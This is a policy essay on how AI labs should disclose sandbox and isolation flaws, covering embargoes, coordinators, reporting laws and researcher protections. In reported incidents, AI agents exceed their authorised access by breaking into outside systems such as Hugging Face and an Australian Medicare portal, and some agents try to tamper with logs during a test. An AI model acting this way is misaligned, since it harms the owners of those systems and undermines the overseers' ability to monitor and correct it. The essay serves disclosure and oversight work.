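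Only the first three answers can differ between companies. In the Oligo case, one engine's developers might have had a fix while another's hadn't yet read the report. A coordinator who knows this has to decide whether the first team should wait to publish its fix. Publishing at once lets attackers look for the same mistake in the other engine, but waiting leaves the first team's users exposed in order to protect the other team's.

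Under Vultron, an embargo ends when the public learns of the flaw, and should end early if attackers are already using it. A lab that discovers its agents have used a shared flaw against an outside company therefore has a strong reason to warn every user immediately, even without a patch.

### What happened with Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known test of a large embargo began on June 1, 2017, when Google Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. These flaws let a program read memory it should not have had access to, which is especially serious for cloud hosts that put several customers on one machine. No company could fix the problem alone, because chip makers had to change the processors' built-in instructions and the makers of operating systems and browsers had to change their own code.

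The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. But Linux developers had to make some of their changes in public, and outsiders noticed that the changes were large and hurried. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on January 2, and the companies published the next day.

The long embargo gave the largest cloud hosts time to protect much of their infrastructure and developers of the main operating systems time to finish or nearly finish their fixes. The secret held for about seven months, although many people at several competing companies knew it.

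The companies left others out to achieve this. Smaller cloud hosts learned of the flaws from the news and had to improvise. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the story broke. CERT/CC wasn't told in advance either. It first advised the public to replace the affected processors, advice it soon withdrew and probably would not have given with a few weeks' notice.

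Secrecy among those told early also caused trouble. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, complained later in 2018 that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux from working with one another until the last week of December 2017. In January 2018, Intel had to tell customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly. Telling more people early might not have prevented this, but more testers would have had more chances to catch the problem.

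The embargo also protected less than it seemed to, since other research teams independently found the same flaws while it was in force.

AI labs can perhaps learn most from the leak, which began with repair work that anyone could watch. Suppliers of open-source sandbox software face the same problem. Warning two more people at each lab may add less risk than writing the patch in public does. If only the five largest labs hear about a flaw in a component that fifty companies use, the warning protects the companies already best able to protect themselves. A coordinator should warn those who are exposed and can act on the warning, whatever their size.

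### Who could coordinate

Five kinds of organisation could pass a warning between labs.

| Coordinator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Writes the fix and may know its customers | Has reasons to delay, and can't reach unknown users |
| CERT/CC | Can contact many vendors and publish if they stall | Doesn't know what labs run internally |
| Frontier Model Forum | Gives large labs a direct line to one another | Covers only its members |
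| A government body | Can reach other governments and critical industries | May want to keep a flaw for spying |
| A new clearinghouse | Could notify all affected labs at once | Doesn't exist yet |

The supplier has to be involved in any case. JFrog could directly protect the copies of Artifactory in its own cloud, and it says it told customers who run their own copies to upgrade to versions that already contained the fix. A supplier acting as coordinator should also notify customers before a fix is ready if a safe workaround exists, though this means admitting to all of them that the product has a flaw the supplier can't yet fix.

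CERT/CC is the natural choice when a flaw affects several suppliers, or when the only supplier doesn't respond. It sells no products and has no reason to favour any lab. But it usually deals with vendors, so it may not have a contact at a lab that only runs the affected component. Labs could easily fix this by each naming a security contact and telling CERT/CC, in confidence, which critical components they use. That list would be valuable to thieves, so it should leave out versions and settings.

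The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement is the fastest existing way to share a workaround privately. But the Forum said it covers matters unique to frontier AI, which arguably excludes a flaw in an ordinary package server. The members could settle this by stating that the agreement covers any flaw that lets a model out of its sandbox.

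Outsiders also can't tell how much the labs use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the labs to use it heavily for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Yearly counts of warnings sent and received would also let members spot a free rider. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to write a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking, which is some evidence that rivals can cooperate on such matters.

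A government body can reach hospitals, banks and foreign agencies that no lab could contact in confidence. But some agencies attack computer systems as well as defend them, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. A lab that reports a flaw to the NSA should therefore tell the vendor at the same time, so that the vendor knows about it whatever the agency decides.

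### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new organisation to receive jailbreak reports year-round. It would check reporters' identities, grade the reports on a common scale, and notify every affected lab and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the labs provide, and release statistics on how long each lab took to fix its models.

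Notifying labs simultaneously would be just as useful for isolation flaws, because no lab would get a head start. The rest of the proposal suits these flaws less well, because they already have a public scoring system and a supplier can normally write one fix for everyone. A clearinghouse would also hold details of many unfixed flaws in one place, and Longpre and colleagues warn that such a collection would attract attackers. For isolation flaws, giving CERT/CC more money and better lab contacts would probably achieve most of the same benefit sooner.

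An earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), proposed that researchers report flaws in general-purpose AI on standard forms and follow agreed rules of engagement. It also proposed that developers run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and that the industry build shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it concerns.

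FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, is an attempt to build parts of this. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not take reports involving such material, but explains where to send them. For other flaws, reporters see only the questions that fit their earlier answers. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

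The tool then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. If the report names a model, the tool adds the model's developer to the list of recipients, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can choose among dozens of recipients and send the report to all of them at once, or download it without sending it to anyone. By default, the tool keeps no copy on a server.

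Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The security researchers among them used early prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found before, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. These trials tested whether people can use the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed sooner.

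FLARE-AI also isn't yet ready for flaws that labs share through their suppliers. Its automatic routing relies on the model named in the report, but a flaw in a package server doesn't belong to any model. FLARE-AI lists flaws that spread through the AI supply chain as future work. One click can also send the same details to dozens of organisations, which could tell too many people about the flaw. For isolation flaws, the tool would be safer if it produced two versions of each report, a full one for the supplier and a short warning with a workaround for everyone else.

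### Would antitrust law forbid it?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output. Labs may worry that private calls between their security teams will look suspicious, especially if the advice is to stop running tests. A lab whose rivals all pause for three weeks could gain from the delay, and a plaintiff might argue that this was the purpose of the calls.

In April 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law, which they enforce, should not be a barrier to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The following year Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about threats,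 including security vulnerabilities, to protect their systems. The act lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it temporarily, so a lab shouldn't rely on it alone.

This leaves labs plenty of room to warn one another if they keep the messages short, so the legal worry is a weak reason to send none. A message that names the product, the type of flaw and a workaround would not help rivals fix prices or delay a release. Each lab should decide for itself whether to stop its tests, and nobody on the call should discuss model release dates. Labs that are still nervous can send the warning through the supplier or CERT/CC without contacting each other directly.

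### When rivals told a government first

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

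The news reached other people in stages. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

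This case resembles the short warning that labs could send about a sandbox component, because people learned what to do without learning how an attack would work. Two competitors also agreed on one public message. But the companies haven't said when they told each other, so the case is a better precedent for telling a government than for telling a rival.

The critics' main complaint is that the public was told too little to judge the danger. The day before the joint statement, Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government had not said which algorithms were weak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had posted a single statement without technical details and not linked to it from its home page. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy. This left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical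 information. The joint statement didn't resolve this complaint, because it didn't name the algorithms either.

Even specialists were confused. In *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Shostack (2026) found the NSA's guidance unclear and sent readers to outside experts. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe mixed messages from government and industry, a plunge in cryptocurrencies and a jump in security companies' shares. By Saturday a US official was telling people they did not need to hoard food.

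A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled its findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, differently. On November 16 it shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose a break. When Anthropic published the results on November 30, readers also got an independent judgement of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, explained that the attack needed vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, and advised everyone to continue the move to the new standards.

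That process caused alarm, because the group's website had promised a statement and people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that everyone should have waited patiently and that responsible communication sometimes means waiting to communicate. But it is hard to wait patiently after reading that something is wrong but not what it is. Anyone issuing a notice about a shared flaw should at least name the product, say what users need to do and give a date for more information.

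Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between labs, security agencies and researchers. But she opposes slowing the research itself, and doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). If they do spread, secrecy gives defenders only limited time.

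Companies may need a long time to respond to a mathematical weakness in an algorithm, because no supplier can patch it and they have to replace the algorithm. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. A supplier can usually repair a flaw in a sandbox component within weeks, and after that there is much less reason to withhold the details. Labs abroad may also be running the same component, and a warning sent only to the US government would not reach them.

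## What must labs report by law, and are researchers protected?

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell JFrog about the flaws in Artifactory, or to tell Hugging Face whose models had broken in. Newer laws in Europe and the United States require some reports, but mostly after an attack or serious harm, and none covers a sandbox flaw that nobody has exploited. Under the American laws, a lab doesn't have to report stolen weights until the theft hurts someone or does enormous damage. Researchers who look for flaws have some protection, but much of it depends on prosecutors' policies and on promises that the labs interpret.

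### Reporting a flaw, reporting an incident and telling the victim

A lab can promptly make one of three kinds of report and neglect the others. A flaw report goes to whoever can repair the product. An incident report goes to an authority, so that it can investigate what went wrong or warn others. A victim notice goes to the affected person or organisation, so that they can change passwords, fix the weakness and look for damage. OpenAI reported a flaw when it wrote to JFrog on July 6, and notified a victim when it contacted Hugging Face on July 20.

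The main European and American rules, as they stand in December 2026, deal mostly with incident reports.

| Rule, and who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: makers of software and devices | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a full notice | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | Affected users do; others usually after a fix |
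| EU AI Act: makers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically |
| EU code of practice: labs that sign it | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for stolen weights or a cyberattack | The same | Not automatically |
| California's SB 53: frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Only through a summary, from 2027 |
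| New York's RAISE Act: large frontier developers, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish individual reports |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround for an exploited flaw becomes available. The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that it covers products already on the market. The duty applies to a coding agent that a lab sells in Europe, but not to a sandbox the lab built for itself and never sold.

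The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts labs' reports to the state from public records requests. Legislators and the governor may see the reports, but their copies may omit what a company calls a trade secret, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

New York gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. How much stricter New York's deadline is in practice depends largely on when the 72 hours start. Under the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a lab that spends a month deciding what happened could still report on time. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, only the state can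 enforce the Act, so a victim can't sue under it if a lab doesn't report.

### How the rules apply to three cases

| Rule | Unused sandbox flaw | Model breaks into an outside company | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Only from the maker of an exploited product | Only from the maker of an exploited product |
| EU AI Act and code | No report | Probably, if the breach is serious | Yes, within 5 days for labs that signed the code |
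| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | No report | Only after injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by the model | Only after injury or catastrophic harm |

If OpenAI's staff had found the token flaw in Artifactory by reading the code, before any agent exploited it, neither OpenAI nor JFrog would have had to tell an authority. TechTarget explains that the European reporting duty excludes routine bugs and flaws that a vendor patches before anyone exploits them. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to tell a component's maker about flaws they find in it. This will cover flaws a lab finds in a library inside a product it sells, but not flaws in a program it only uses internally.

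**A model in someone else's systems.** Had today's rules applied in July, JFrog might have had to send its first warning to European authorities by July 7, a day after hearing from OpenAI. The reporting period starts even if a company learns of an attack from a customer's complaint or a news story, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, and it is unclear whether an agent trying to cheat on a test is a malicious actor. Either way, OpenAI would have had no duty under this Act, because it was JFrog's customer.

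California requires labs to report a break-in that injures nobody only if it causes catastrophic harm or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke it. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a test, and that incident may have been reportable because the test was of hacking ability, not deception. The public can't find out whether OpenAI reported it.

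None of these rules requires a lab whose model breaks into a company's systems to tell that company. Data-protection laws usually require the organisation that held the data to warn the people affected, but it can do so only if it knows about the intrusion. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Claude's break-ins, which two of the victims hadn't noticed, probably no one would have been legally required to disclose them.

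**Stolen weights.** The European code covers the theft of weights. The American laws count a theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a lab would not have to report one under these laws until someone traced an injury to the stolen copy. However, a large developer must publish how it protects unreleased weights and must not make materially false statements about following those rules. A lab that boasted about its protections while hiding a theft might therefore break the law. A listed company may also have to tell investors about a theft it judges material to its business, under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023.

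### What late notice cost in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact account of the delay, based on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

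| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it internally | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its first email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Email until Services Australia confirmed the flaw | September 10 to 15 | 5 |
| Confirmation until the prime minister told the public | September 15 to 24 | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident, so the first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before telling the government. It said it wanted to investigate and give a full account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

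OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place. It described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an inbox where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. People normally report flaws this way, but it is a poor way to tell a government that your software has broken into its systems. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Australia caused some of that delay, but a phone call to the national cyber security centre would probably have avoided most of it.

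An AI agent found a security flaw in the portal without being asked to look for one, and for 83 days nobody who could fix it knew about it. Anyone with a similar agent could have found the same flaw. Investigators also had to reconstruct in September what had happened in June. There is no evidence that the delay led to further theft, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records or personal information.

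Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's late reporting may have hurt it more than the breach did. Albanese's government now plans an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties on companies that don't report incidents rapidly. It has accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The legislation is due in 2027.

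Under a staged deadline like the European one, OpenAI could have sent a two-sentence report in August and the full account in September, instead of having to choose between a quick report and a complete one. But the European Act wouldn't have covered the breach, because OpenAI didn't make the portal, and California's law probably wouldn't have either, because nobody was hurt. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

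OpenAI also decided for itself which incidents to disclose. Agents had accessed sites belonging to three other Australian bodies, and OpenAI judged that one of these cases didn't meet its criterion because the access "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI may have been right, but without a legal definition, nobody else had a say in the decision.

### What a researcher risks

A person who did what OpenAI's agent did could face prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue over losses of $5,000 or more. Because laws like this depend on intent, they apply more readily to an honest researcher who means to get in than to a lab where nobody intended the break-in.

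Isolation flaws pose particular legal difficulties for researchers. Someone who tests a coding agent's sandbox on their own laptop doesn't break into anyone else's system, though the product's licence may forbid taking it apart. Someone who escapes from a hosted sandbox reaches a machine that belongs to the lab or its cloud host, and may be able to access other customers' data. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. The ruling is little help to researchers trying to show that they can get past a barrier meant to keep them out.

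In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It doesn't cover people who look for flaws in order to extort a system's owner.

The policy made prosecution much less likely, but it binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still bring charges under its own law, a company can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. It also gives researchers no protection abroad. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, included no defence for honest research. The policy is worded in terms of security flaws, so it clearly covers research on sandbox escapes but may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives harmful advice.

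Contracts create a separate risk. A lab can close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms of service, without having to prove a crime or go to court. Losing an account may be the more common worry for people who study hosted models, since they can't continue their work without one.

### When the lab decides who acted in good faith

A company can remove part of this risk by offering a safe harbour, but more than a third of the AI companies surveyed by Piao and colleagues had no reporting policy that could include one.

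Anthropic promises in its bug bounty rules not to take legal action over research that follows them, but only if the researcher acts in good faith "in our sole determination". In a dispute, Anthropic would therefore decide whether its own promise applies, although it says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows the rules. It also promises that later changes to the policy won't affect flaws already reported.

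Some of Anthropic's conditions are ambiguous. Reports must be "unconditional", and researchers may not threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. Google Project Zero tells every vendor that it will publish after 90 days. An independent researcher who told Anthropic the same might reasonably wonder whether the company would consider that a condition or a threat. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws, but it is hard to be sure a test is legal when that depends on whether the owner authorised it. Anthropic promises not to sue but doesn't explicitly say that the research is authorised.

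HackerOne introduced a clearer standard text for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, to waive terms of service that would restrict that testing, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 use the company's own wording instead.

A lab can't guarantee that others won't take legal action against a researcher. If a researcher escapes a lab's sandbox and reaches a cloud host's machine, the host can sue regardless of what the lab has said. A researcher looking for flaws in suppliers' software may need permission from several companies, and asking for it tells all of them what the researcher is looking for.

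### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees often know about isolation failures long before outsiders do, as some of OpenAI's did in May.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

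The danger reported has to be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show for a flaw in a package server. Reporting a violation may be easier. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, including the parts on protecting unreleased weights and on models that get around oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these requirements are legally binding, so the whistleblower protections cover reports that a lab has broken them. An engineer who could show that the lab was ignoring its own published rules wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

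But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who maintains the package server may not qualify, and a contractor at an outside evaluation firm doesn't. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to suppliers, other labs or journalists. An employee who told JFrog about a flaw without permission, after managers had refused to report it, would be following coordinated disclosure practice but would have no protection under the act.

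European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act, and they protect contractors as well as employees. They can also protect someone who goes public, for instance after an authority has failed to act. But the rules cover only reports of violations, and a lab doesn't commit a violation by failing to report a flaw that nobody has exploited.

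### Should labs have to report flaws that nobody has used?

If the law requires labs to report a flaw only after it causes harm, authorities may learn of it too late to prevent the harm. An authority that had received reports of earlier weaknesses from several labs might have seen before July that package servers were a common way out of sandboxes, and warned everyone to disconnect them. Without a legal duty to report, nobody outside a lab can tell how many holes it finds in its sandboxes each year.

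Aviation offers some support for this view. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional mistake. But that system is voluntary, so it is better evidence for protecting people who report than for requiring reports. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Australia's review recommended exploring similar protections for AI companies that disclose near misses. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* also asked the review to consider reporting rules for "AI-identified cyber vulnerabilities". The published recommendation on mandatory reports mentions misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but not flaws that nobody has exploited.

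China already has such a duty, and its experience is the best argument against one. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with organisations linked to Chinese intelligence. Microsoft had already suggested that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. When an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, in late 2021, Alibaba told the program's maintainers before the ministry, which then suspended a partnership with the company's cloud business for six months.

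Even a well-meaning government can lose control of the security flaws it stores. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use until an anonymous group published the attack code in April 2017. Criminals and hostile states used it within weeks, even though Microsoft had released a patch in March. Reports could also leak from Europe's new platform, which holds details of flaws that may have no fix yet. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls it "an extraordinary target". National response teams may delay sharing a report with other countries for security reasons, but someone still has to store it. A collection of unused flaws would be worth far more to a thief than Europe's, which includes only flaws that attackers already know.

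Compulsory reporting could also discourage labs from looking for flaws. A lab that searched its sandboxes with its best model might find hundreds, and would then have to report each one, creating a long record for a regulator or plaintiff to read. A lab that searched less would look safer. The authority would also have to read every report, and most of what AI scanners found in curl turned out to be ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

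These objections are strong against a duty to send technical details before a fix exists, but much weaker against a short report after the repair that gives only the flaw's type, severity and dates. A thief or an intelligence service could do little with that information. The report would come too late to protect another lab running the same component, but it would give regulators a first count of how often isolation fails before anyone gets hurt.
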